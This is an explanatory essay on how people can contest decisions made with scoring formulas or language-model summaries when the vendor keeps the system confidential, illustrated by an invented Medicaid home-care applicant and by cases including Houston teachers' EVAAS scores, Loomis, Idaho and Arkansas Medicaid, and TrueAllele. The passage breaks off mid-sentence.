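# Challenging AI-assisted decisions without access to the model

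## What a challenger needs to see and who holds it

Public agencies, employers, insurers and lenders use software to decide, or help their staff decide, who gets a benefit, a job, medical care or credit. Some of this software is a fixed formula that adds up points, and some is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes summaries and recommendations on request. People who believe a decision was wrong often cannot examine the software, because a private company built it and keeps its workings confidential. How much this hinders their challenge depends on what they are trying to prove.

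These disputes usually involve three parties. The challenger is the person or group contesting a decision that affects them. The deployer is the body that uses the system to make the decision, such as an employer, insurer or agency. The vendor is the company that built or runs the system. The challenger normally has legal dealings only with the deployer, but the vendor holds much of the evidence.

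### A home-care case and its paper trail

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. About 4.5 million people a year receive this care, according to KFF's *What is Medicaid Home Care (HCBS)?* Many states use algorithms designed by private contractors to decide who qualifies, according to WBUR's *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid* (2025). *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil for the research group Upturn, compares the rules of five states, which are scoring formulas applied to a standard questionnaire, not language models. A language model is more likely to be used a step earlier, to condense a long file. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) notes that care services in the US and UK already use them to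 summarise case notes.

Dana Whitlock, an invented applicant, has multiple sclerosis and receives 38 hours of home care a week. When she applies to renew it, the state agency sends her 140-page file to a vendor's language model, which returns a one-page summary. A caseworker reads the summary and rates her needs on a standard form. A scoring formula turns the ratings into 21 hours a week. In its letter, the agency gives "reduced need for assistance" as the reason for the cut and does not mention the model.

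| Item | Who normally holds it | What it would reveal in Whitlock's case |
|---|---|---|
| Input data: the file and assessments | Deployer; the vendor may keep a copy | A 2023 note lists her sister as her evening carer, but the sister has since moved away |
| Output: the summary, ratings and hours | Deployer, and the vendor's logs | The summary omits two falls that a nurse recorded |
| Prompt: the text instructions and material given to the model | Vendor, or the deployer if its staff wrote it | The model had instructions to stress what clients can still do |
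| Logs: records made when the system ran, showing inputs, version, output and any human action | Vendor, sometimes the deployer | The caseworker approved the ratings 50 seconds after opening the summary |
| Code or weights | Vendor, or an AI company that supplies the vendor | How the model behaves in general, and little about her |
| Test results | Vendor; the deployer if it ran a trial | Whether anyone compared the summaries with nurses' findings |
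| Contract | Deployer and vendor | Whether the agency can demand the logs, and what uses it paid for |
| Staff instructions | Deployer | Whether caseworkers must read the whole file |

Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a trained model outputs. A programmer can read the code of a scoring formula line by line, but nobody can tell from reading a language model's weights why it left out two falls. A challenger would mainly use the weights for testing. White-box access means being able to inspect the weights or code and the internal computation, while black-box access means being able only to submit inputs and see outputs.

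The logs are the hardest item to replace. A language model can write a different summary of the same file each time it runs, and vendors update their models, so a rerun six months later would not establish what the caseworker read.

### What it means to contest a decision

Legal scholars discuss Whitlock's problem as one of contestability. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on procedural due process, the US constitutional right to notice and a meaningful hearing before government takes away liberty or property. It sorts the possible designs along two axes, from precise rules to open standards and from pure procedure to substantive rights. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* treats contestability as a due-process requirement across much of government decision-making. The constitutional right binds only government,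 so a private employer or insurer owes a challenger only what statutes and contracts require.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. It separates this from recourse, which is advice on what to change to do better next time. Recourse does not help Whitlock, because qualifying that way would mean becoming more disabled. The paper also distinguishes evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the result, and requires only the first. A challenger without the model can often meet the first standard alone, but she needs the deployer to run something before she can meet the second.

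An explanation alone does not give a challenger what she needs. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who is told that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision but still cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence.

### Five grounds of challenge

A challenger can argue that the input data were wrong, that the system miscalculated the score, that it does not measure what its makers claim, that it discriminates, or that the deployer used it without authority or despite promising human judgment. The challenger needs different items from the table for each argument.

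Errors in the input data are the easiest to prove. Whitlock needs her file and something that shows where her sister lives now. Huang and Grote recommend showing a person her own record, because she can then check every entry. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, states which change in her data would have changed the result ("with a lower debt-to-income ratio you would have got the loan"), so it exposes a data error only if it happens to concern the faulty entry. Whitlock must then show that the error mattered. For this, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, propose "what-if" access, a limited number of runs on inputs that the person chooses. If the corrected entry reverses the outcome, the deployer can defend its decision only by doubting its own model. The deployer or vendor can do the rerun without handing over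 the model.

To check whether a formula's score was miscalculated, Whitlock needs the caseworker's ratings and the exact formula in force on the day, and can then redo the sum. Upturn's *Calculated Need* describes how states' formulas differ in the questions they count, the minimum ratings they require and the weights they assign. A challenger on this ground therefore needs the system's logic, though a page of rules may be enough. For a language model, the corresponding error is a summary that departs from the file, and the evidence is the two documents side by side. Rickman's results suggest looking for omissions, which accounted for most of the differences between summaries. Across nearly 1.6 million checks for 54 medical terms, the four models he tested introduced a term missing from the original only 18 times, though these checks covered named diagnoses and would have missed other kinds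 of invention. A reader who sees only the summary cannot notice an omission, so a hearing officer without the full file is in the same position as the caseworker.

Checking whether a system measures what its makers claim takes evidence from many cases, so here the challenger depends most on other people's work. The designers may have chosen a poor stand-in for what they wanted to know. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs to represent health needs. The evidence is in validation studies, which compare the system's results with an independent measure such as a nurse's visit, and the vendor usually holds them. If the vendor never ran any, that is useful to know too. A system that is accurate on average can still be wrong about Whitlock, and in that case she can bring an assessment by her own doctor. Freiesleben and colleagues class this as overruling evidence, which is information outside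 the model's inputs that would reverse the decision. It requires no access to the system.

They add a statistical argument for systems that return a yes or no. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 equally good models by the same procedure, and 30 of them would have approved an applicant whom the chosen model rejected. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her, so the probability that the lender's model erred is at least 30 per cent. The argument assumes that her data are correct, that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it picked, and that somebody can train the rival models, which in practice means the vendor or an expert with the training data. The nearest equivalent for Whitlock is easier, since it means running the same file and prompt many times and counting how often the falls disappear. Freiesleben and colleagues are much less hopeful about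 the standard explanation tools. They prove that even when a tool's output conflicts with a sound human intuition, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near the person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision.

Discrimination can mean treating a person differently because of a trait such as sex or race, or it can mean disparate impact, which is shown by the unequal results of a neutral-looking practice, without proof of intent. Rickman's experiment shows how to test for different treatment using only a model's inputs and outputs. He took 617 care records from a London local authority, produced a male and a female version of each, and had the models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference by gender. Google's Gemma mentioned men's physical and mental health problems more often and in blunter words. For example, where the man had "delirium,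 a chest infection, and Covid 19", the woman had "subsequent health complications". Both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current ones, but the method works on any model. Rickman could run these models himself because their makers had published the weights, but Whitlock would need the vendor to run the test or to give her expert black-box access to the same version with the same prompt.

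A challenger would also need to run more than one query. Huang and Grote point out that a model may favour white men even if it favours neither white applicants nor men overall, so a tester has to check traits in combination. Counting each trait on its own, two traits give three combinations to test and five give 31. Huang and Grote want the challenger to choose the queries, because a deployer that chose which results to disclose could pick harmless ones. Repeated queries can let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data, so they accept a cap on the number.

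To show disparate impact, a challenger needs records of outcomes across many people, which the deployer holds. Stewart cites the US settlement with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software used a simple age cut-off to reject older applicants. The pattern in the results revealed the cut-off. The same kind of record would reveal that a language model favoured one group, although the gap between groups would probably be smaller and the statistics more open to argument.

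A claim that the agency used the model without authority doesn't depend on how good the model is. To support it, Whitlock would rely on the contract, the staff instructions, the logs and the caseworker's testimony. She has an argument if the contract covers summaries for filing but the agency used them to set hours, or if staff had to read the whole file and the log shows that nobody opened it. The 50 seconds in the log are suggestive but not conclusive, because the caseworker may have known her for years. The agency may reply that a human made the decision. Huang and Grote leave such mixed decisions out of their analysis as too complicated, but they explain why that reply is hard to assess. A person with the final say can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one, so the challenger must find out what the person did with it.

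None of these grounds requires the model's weights, though a formula is sometimes necessary and a test run often helps. Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 is consistent with this. Challengers with partial access, who had outputs or aggregate patterns but lacked the inputs or the logic, won 56 of the 58 cases that had ended. Those with no access won 1 of 11. These figures are weaker than they look because one researcher did all the coding, a settlement of $50,000 or more counted as a win, and, as Stewart acknowledges, strong cases are more likely to reach court. In borderline cases, he also coded access as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, so the success rate for partial access partly reflects how he defined the category.

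### Routes to the evidence

The easiest way for a challenger to get information is to rely on a duty to give reasons. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, in the text current in July 2026, a Medicaid agency must normally send notice at least 10 days before it cuts services, with a clear statement of the specific reasons and the regulations behind them. "Reduced need for assistance" is arguably too vague to comply. A letter listing which ratings fell would let Whitlock see at once that evening care was the problem. A challenger can use the reasons to choose which ground to pursue, but they rarely reveal that software was involved and prove nothing about it.

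A hearing lets Whitlock examine her case file and every record the agency will use, bring witnesses and cross-examine the agency's. An official who took no part in the original decision must decide the case using only evidence introduced at the hearing. If she asks for the hearing before the cut takes effect, the agency must generally keep paying for 38 hours until the decision, though it may try to recover the cost if she loses. The hearing officer has a right to necessary agency information, but that may not include the vendor's material, such as a log on its servers. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues for closing this gap by guaranteeing reviewers access to model- or system-level materials when the reasoning in an individual case depends on them.

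Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can be ordered to hand over relevant evidence. It can cover much more than a hearing, including emails, test results and other people's outcomes, although requests must be proportional to the needs of the case. It also costs far more, and most European legal systems have nothing so broad. A party must produce what it has in its possession, custody or control. Some US federal courts define control as the legal right to obtain a document on demand, while others ask whether the party has the practical ability to get it. If an agency's contract doesn't mention logs but its vendor sends them whenever asked, the agency might have to produce them under the practical test but not the legal one. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, explains this split in its *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"*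 (2024). It recommends that courts drop the practical test and that a party without control promptly tell its opponent that a third party holds the material.

Whitlock's lawyer can then send the vendor a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence, which can go to people and companies outside the lawsuit. The federal rule, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois publishes, covers inspection, copying, testing or sampling, so a subpoena could seek a test run as well as documents. The vendor can ask the court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. According to the rule's text on Justia, the court must do so if the subpoena demands privileged matter or imposes an undue burden, and may do so if it would expose a trade secret. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes steps to keep confidential.

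Anyone may file a public-records request with a government body, even if they have not sued and the decision does not affect them. A request is a good way to seek the contract, the staff instructions, the purchasing papers and any tests the agency ran. Public-records laws generally exempt trade secrets and other people's personal data, and they do not apply to private employers or insurers. Upturn's fact sheet on *Calculated Need* refers advocates to a list of questions for analysing a state's formula. Medicaid agencies must also open their past hearing decisions to the public, subject to privacy safeguards, so Whitlock could look for others who lost hours the same way.

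In a data-access request, a person asks an organisation for the information it holds about her. European data protection law gives people this right against both companies and public bodies, and US health-privacy rules give a narrower right to health records. A request is a good way to get the input data and often the output, including the summary. It does not cover other people's results, so it cannot provide the evidence needed to show disparate impact. Freiesleben and colleagues interpret European law broadly and argue that people already have some legal rights to the evidence their framework calls for.

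### Confidential material

When a vendor objects to disclosure on grounds of secrecy, the usual compromise is a protective order, a court order that lets named people inspect confidential material and forbids them to spread it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for US judges, explains that the parties must first try to agree privately. If they can't, the side that wants secrecy must show the court "good cause", which takes a specific showing of harm. For one set of administrative hearings, the Code of Federal Regulations lets a judge fix the time and place of disclosure, limit who is present, or have a trade secret revealed "only in a specified way". Under terms like these, Whitlock's expert might read the prompt on a vendor's laptop in a lawyer's office and be unable to discuss it with her.

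In camera review means that the judge or authority inspects the material without the other party seeing it. It can settle whether a document is really secret or relevant. It is a poor way to settle whether a model works, because the judge may lack the training to spot a flaw, and the challenger cannot point out flaws in a document she has never seen.

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications made for legal advice out of evidence. It is harder to overcome than trade secrecy because a protective order does not normally give the other side access to privileged material. If the agency's lawyers commissioned a bias test of the summaries to advise on legal risk, the agency may be able to withhold the report. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the summaries, the files and the hours awarded remain open to discovery, and Whitlock's expert can run a new test on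 them.

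## Houston teachers' scores: the constitutional right to check a government score

In Houston, Texas, a private software company calculated scores that could lead to a teacher's dismissal. It did not show its formula to the teachers or the school district, so neither could recalculate the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers to pursue a claim that this denied them procedural due process. The program was a statistical model, not modern AI, but the same problem arises whenever a public body acts on a result that nobody outside the vendor can check.

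### How the score worked

From the 2011-12 school year, the district judged teachers on instructional practice, professional expectations and student performance. Student performance counted for half the total from 2012 to 2014 and for 30 per cent in 2014-15. To measure it, the district licensed the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) from the software company SAS. "Value-added" models try to estimate how much a teacher contributed to her students' progress on standardised tests.

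EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far a figure is likely to be off by chance. Fixed cut-offs turned the resulting index into one of five ratings.

| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| -1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
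| -2 to just under -1 | Below |
| Under -2 | Well below |

Suppose two teachers' students grew by the same amount, three points less than the state average. If the first teacher's standard error is 2, her index is -1.5 and she is rated "below". If the second teacher's is 1.4, her index is about -2.1 and she is rated "well below". The teachers' expert, Rothstein, pointed out that the difference between -2.01 and -1.99 is not meaningful, but the two numbers get different ratings.

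In 2012 the district added low value-added results to its reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of its "ineffective" teachers, those with the lowest rating (an EVAAS score of -2 or lower), and judged principals partly on whether the district met the goal. It reported that 20.3, 24.4 and 25 per cent of ineffective teachers left in the three school years to 2014. The district maintained that nobody lost a job solely because of a score, but the judge found that the record indicated otherwise. The union identified 12 members whose continuing contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings, so no hearing examined their scores.

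### Why the teachers could demand to check it

The right to due process comes from the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, and to use it the teachers had to show that their jobs were property. Courts treat a job as property if the employer has given up the right to end it at will. Houston could dismiss teachers on continuing contracts only for good cause, so they had a property interest in their jobs. Teachers on probationary or fixed-term contracts had the same interest until the term ended. The district objected that plaintiffs must already have lost something. The judge replied that this might be true of a claim for money, but the union and the nine teachers who sued wanted an order against the use of the scores, which required only a realistic threat of loss.

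The court then had to decide what process the teachers were due. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Texas federal courts, had held in 1970 that a school must tell a teacher the cause of her dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error in it. Texas law already gave teachers a hearing, a representative and the right to cross-examine witnesses. The teachers argued that such a hearing could not expose a miscalculated score, because they had neither the algorithm nor the data.

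Most of the evidence that teachers could not check their scores came from the district itself. It admitted that it never verified or audited the scores it received from SAS and paid nobody else to do so. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available to them. Rothstein could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far greater access to the underlying code than any teacher would get. The judge took his failure as confirmation that the scores could not be checked. It does not prove that any score was wrong, but the teachers did not have to prove that.

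The district accepted that mistakes could happen. In an FAQ, it told teachers that it would not correct an individual teacher's score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district at extra cost, and the new run might change every other teacher's report. The judge inferred that if one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone's.

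When the teachers asked for the algorithm in discovery, the district replied that it was a trade secret outside the district's "custody, control, or possession". That reply often ends a request for documents, but here it helped the teachers because it showed that the district was ready to dismiss people over a number it could not explain.

The judge relied most on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a Fifth Circuit case from 1982. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine, and the samples no longer existed when they wanted a retest. The appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to cross-examine its director. The Houston judge thought the teachers had a stronger case in one respect, because drug testing is a routine way to detect a physical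 substance, whereas the district admitted that scholars were still arguing about value-added scores.

The comparison with a lost sample fits a language model even better than it fits EVAAS. SAS could presumably run EVAAS again on the same data, but an agency that keeps no log of a language model's run may have nothing to retest. A challenger such as Whitlock could cite *Banks* to argue that the missing log made her hearing unfair. The agency would reply that the laboratory test was the only real evidence against the controllers, while a caseworker also had the full file.

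Houston made a version of that reply, calling the EVAAS score only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. The judge did not believe that an officer would feel free to ignore the number the district used to define ineffective teachers. The district also argued that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. But SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, so an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating.

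### A correct score and a valid score

The judge defined accuracy narrowly: a score was accurate if SAS had applied its own method properly, with the right data and working software. He considered separately whether the score measured how good a teacher was. A score would be inaccurate, for example, if the software credited a teacher with another teacher's students. If the software worked as designed but the design marked down teachers of children still learning English, their scores would be accurate but invalid. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the teachers claimed the scores risked marking down teachers of English learners and teachers of high achievers.

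The due-process claim that survived concerned only whether the scores were calculated correctly. The teachers also argued that the scores were invalid because EVAAS was biased by the type and size of class, and its results swung widely and conflicted with other measures of teaching. This was a substantive due process claim, which asks whether a policy is a rational way to reach a legitimate goal. Governments pass this test very easily, since a debatable link between the policy and the goal is enough. Rothstein himself had agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between EVAAS scores and a teacher's effect on test results. The judge ruled for the district on this claim, reasoning that governments may use blunt tools that produce only marginal results.

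He cited decisions from Florida and Tennessee that had reached the same result. In one, a Tennessee judge reasoned that a model reliable at a 68 per cent confidence level must be rational, because a civil trial needs only 51 per cent. The comparison is loose, since the trial standard applies to all the evidence together and the confidence level to a single estimate, but it illustrates how little a government has to show.

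Two other claims failed. The teachers argued that the system was too vague to tell them how to keep their jobs, but the judge found that they knew a low score could lead to dismissal and had a general account of how EVAAS worked. They also claimed unequal treatment because the district allegedly made supervisors align their classroom ratings with the EVAAS scores. The judge rejected this claim because he did not think the alleged practice classified teachers. He did accept that there was a real factual dispute about whether the district had such a policy, which would mean that the classroom ratings were not an independent check on the scores.

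### The remedy and the settlement

The district warned that the teachers' argument would put SAS out of business by forcing it to reveal its secrets. The judge did not think disclosure was necessary. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes job decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The agency can then use a score that people can check or decide without a score. Some criminal courts have instead chosen disclosure, letting the defence read the source code of the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele under a protective order.

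The decision of May 4, 2017 only denied the district's motion for summary judgment, a request to win without a trial, on the procedural claim. A ruling by one federal trial court does not bind other courts, and the two sides settled in October, so there was no trial and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers cannot independently test or challenge. This restriction applies only to dismissal. The district also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and, as Loewus reports, had not replaced it.

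### A secret score in a criminal sentence

A year earlier, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reached a different result about a score that was just as secret, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program (not a language model) that compares a person's criminal history and interview answers with data about a group. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation and imposed terms totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

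Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the weights it gave each answer as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court accepted that he had this right but held that he had been able to use it. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as his number of arrests, and he could check every one. He had the same report as the judge, and he could argue from other information that the scores were wrong.

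The court then limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry written warnings, including that Northpointe keeps the method secret and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population.

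Loomis could not check the accuracy of his score as the Houston judge defined it, because he could confirm that the inputs were right but not that the software had combined them properly. Because the method was secret, the two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk in itself or only compared men with other men. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". She also objected to the court's refusal to let Northpointe file a brief.

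The two cases must therefore differ in how much weight the score carried, and the Houston judge described COMPAS as a "non-determinative factor". This distinction makes some sense, because a mistake in the score does no harm if the sentence would stand without the score. Loomis's lawyer admitted that he would not be contesting the same sentence if it had never mentioned COMPAS.

The evidence that COMPAS made no difference was thin, however. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and he listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The pre-sentence report had already warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone. The judge did not say that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores until Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The Supreme Court accepted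 this and concluded that he had given COMPAS little or no weight. A judge may sincerely believe that a score made no difference and still be wrong, because a score that confirms his first impression makes him less likely to question it. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limit by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. However, the only direct evidence of which one a judge did is his own account, and his sentence is the one in dispute.

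The distinction is sound in principle, but a deployer can too easily claim that its scores are only one factor among many. The Houston teachers could refute that claim with the district's targets, policy changes and letters, none of which belonged to SAS. Challengers elsewhere can look for similar records, including how often staff depart from a score. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. An agency whose staff almost never disagreed would have trouble describing its scores as one factor among many.

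### Home-care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

In two Medicaid cases closer to Whitlock's situation, the challengers found out what was wrong with the tool. Neither tool was modern AI. Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. An assessor ticked boxes about needs such as feeding and toileting, and the software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman's 2011-12 budget, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

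In July 2011 the state changed the formula's weights, variables and starting sum. The notices gave people their new budget but no reason for the cut, according to the case-summary service Midpage (2015). Some cuts were as high as 42 per cent, according to the complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), the civil-liberties group that represented them. The state called its method a trade secret. Appeals did not help much, because hearing officials would say they lacked the authority and expertise to question the tool's result, the ACLU's lawyer told The Markup for *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

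The group sued in 2012 and soon won an order that restored the old budgets and made the state hand over documents it had used in its calculations. The state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) recounts. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that reducing benefits did deprive people of property.

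The flaws came out in discovery, where the plaintiffs could obtain records and question the state's research analyst under oath because the state held the formula, its data and the staff who understood it. The US District Court for the District of Idaho described what they found in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The state had started with 3,512 people's records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one listed a $24 million budget for one person. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set, and one region of the state was under-represented among them. The state's analyst maintained that the sample was still statistically adequate. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

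Evidence about the tool's results supported him. The state's staff estimated that it produced inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of people. While the state still offered human review, 62 per cent of the reviewed budgets went up. That percentage probably overstates the general error rate, since people with inadequate budgets were more likely to ask for a review. The state had never checked how many people received too little.

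The judge held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process. This goes further than the Houston ruling, which protected the right to check a calculation but let the state use a blunt measure. The Idaho plaintiffs could show how the formula had gone wrong and roughly how many people it failed. The judge weighed that evidence as a risk of error, rather than asking only whether the tool was rational. He gave the state 90 days to file plans to improve the tool and test it regularly.

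He also dealt with a secret that belonged to a company. Part of each budget depended on a commercial test booklet, which the state did not let people copy or use at a hearing. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. The judge noted that assessors added up points by hand across some 17 pages, and that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He decided that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's loss, and that a protective order and disclosure of only the necessary pages could reduce that loss. A few pages would not have been enough to check a Houston score, because each score depended on everyone else's data.

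The case was expensive and slow. By 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees, which the state had to pay. A class settlement that year required a new system, but the state had still not put a fair one in place, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who supervises compliance, to speed up the process.

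Nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to set hours of home care until 2016, when the state switched to a set of rules that fit on about 20 printed pages, according to Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The rules sorted people into categories by some 60 symptoms and conditions, and each category had a fixed number of hours that nurses could not adjust. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who sued for the people affected, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the program lost hours. The Markup reports that during the lawsuit the lawyers discovered that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy when it turned the rules into software, which cut the hours of hundreds of people. This was a calculation error in the Houston judge's sense. The published rules alone would not have revealed it, because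 the mistake was in the vendor's software.

The plaintiffs won on a different ground. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban in 2017 because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method, according to Midpage (2017). State rule-making law requires that notice, and an agency can cure the defect by giving it. In May 2018 a county judge barred the algorithm for the same reason. Within days the state issued an emergency rule that allowed the algorithm without public notice, and the judge held the state in contempt of court, according to the Associated Press (2018). The Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because it concluded that the emergency rule complied with his order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state moved to another system in 2019, but the new one classified about 30 per cent of the people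 already in the program as ineligible for any care.

### Why the right binds only government

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, including state agencies and public school districts. A private school could have dismissed the same teachers over the same EVAAS scores without facing a due-process claim. SAS, the vendor of EVAAS, was not a defendant in the Houston case. A government agency that buys software keeps its constitutional duties, and the vendor does not normally take them on.

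The second condition is that the person has an entitlement to lose. Most private employees in the US have none, because their employers can dismiss them for any reason that a statute or contract does not forbid. Even against a public employer, the right depends on what the person could lose. One of the Tennessee rulings that the Houston judge cited held that teachers had no property interest in a performance bonus, so a secret score could have cost them the bonus without due process. An outside applicant for a teaching job would usually have no entitlement either. Whitlock is better placed because she already receives home care, and the Ninth Circuit treated a cut in such benefits as a loss of property.

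## TrueAllele: source code shown to the defence under a protective order

The Houston judge's remedy, striking down the policy and leaving the secret intact, suits a school district, which can judge its teachers some other way. It is less attractive in a murder trial, where excluding the evidence might free a guilty defendant. The fullest rulings on showing the code to the defence concern TrueAllele, DNA software made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. The defendant is the challenger, the prosecution is the deployer and Cybergenetics is the vendor. TrueAllele is a hand-coded statistical model, not a neural network, so an expert can in principle work out what it does by reading the code.

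### What the software calculates

Forensic scientists compare DNA at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci. A person has at most two variants at each locus, one from each parent. A swab that shows no more than two variants at any locus probably contains one person's DNA, and an analyst can often compare it with a suspect's by hand. A swab from the grip of a gun may show five variants at one locus, which points to at least three people. If there is little DNA, the test may also miss some variants and pick up stray ones from contamination. An analyst often cannot say whose DNA such a sample contains.

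Probabilistic genotyping software uses a mathematical model of how DNA mixes, degrades and shows up in laboratory measurements to calculate a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the measurements if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unrelated person contributed instead. Suppose the pattern at one locus has a probability of 60 per cent if the suspect contributed and 3 per cent if a stranger did. The ratio is 20. If the figures at a second locus are 50 and 5 per cent, its ratio is 10, and the two together give 200 on the usual assumption that loci are independent. Ten loci at 20 each would give about 10 trillion.

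If 10,000 other people were equally likely to have handled the gun, and there was no other evidence, a ratio of 200 would still leave the odds at about 50 to 1 against the suspect's DNA being in the sample. The ratio should therefore not be read as odds of 200 to 1 that the DNA is there. It also depends on the model and on the code that implements it. An error that raised the ratio at each of ten loci by 10 per cent would multiply the total by 2.6. That would hardly matter if the total was 10 trillion, but a result that should have been 1, which favours neither side, would become mild evidence against the defendant.

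### What the defence asked for in Pickett

In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had run. The laboratory tied Pickett to the mask by ordinary analysis, but the gun samples were not good enough for that method. Cybergenetics ran the data through TrueAllele, which identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver and the mask and did not identify Ferrara as a source on any item.

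No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the state asked for a Frye hearing, at which a judge decides whether a scientific technique has gained general acceptance in its field. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote the code, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code of the version used in the case, the third-party code it depended on, and the records of how the company had developed, tested and corrected the software. The trial judge refused. On February 3, 2021, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that ruling in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*.

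The state had relied on 36 validation studies, in which scientists ran TrueAllele on laboratory mixtures or past casework. The appeals judges objected that none of these studies examined whether the code's 170,000 lines correctly carried out the method that Cybergenetics had published. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had called for independent scientists to check both the method and the software. Perlin was an author of six of the seven studies in peer-reviewed journals, and he had advised on the seventh. Upturn told the court that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than all the studies, so it could contain errors introduced after they were done. A breathalyser reading can be checked against a blood test, but nobody can measure the correct likelihood ratio for a swab.

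Eighteen courts had already refused defendants the TrueAllele code. The judges in Pickett's case traced these rulings to a Pennsylvania decision of 2012, when only two studies existed, both with Perlin's involvement, and called the result a "house of cards". Schwartz replied in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* that several of those courts had heard experts on both sides. Some had heard Nathaniel Adams, the software engineer who advised Pickett, and disagreed with him. She was right that these courts did more than copy earlier rulings. But no one had examined the code for the defence when they disagreed with Adams, so they could not know what an examination would have found.

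The Appellate Division did not give every defendant a right to the code. A defendant must show a "particularized need", and the trial judge weighs four things:

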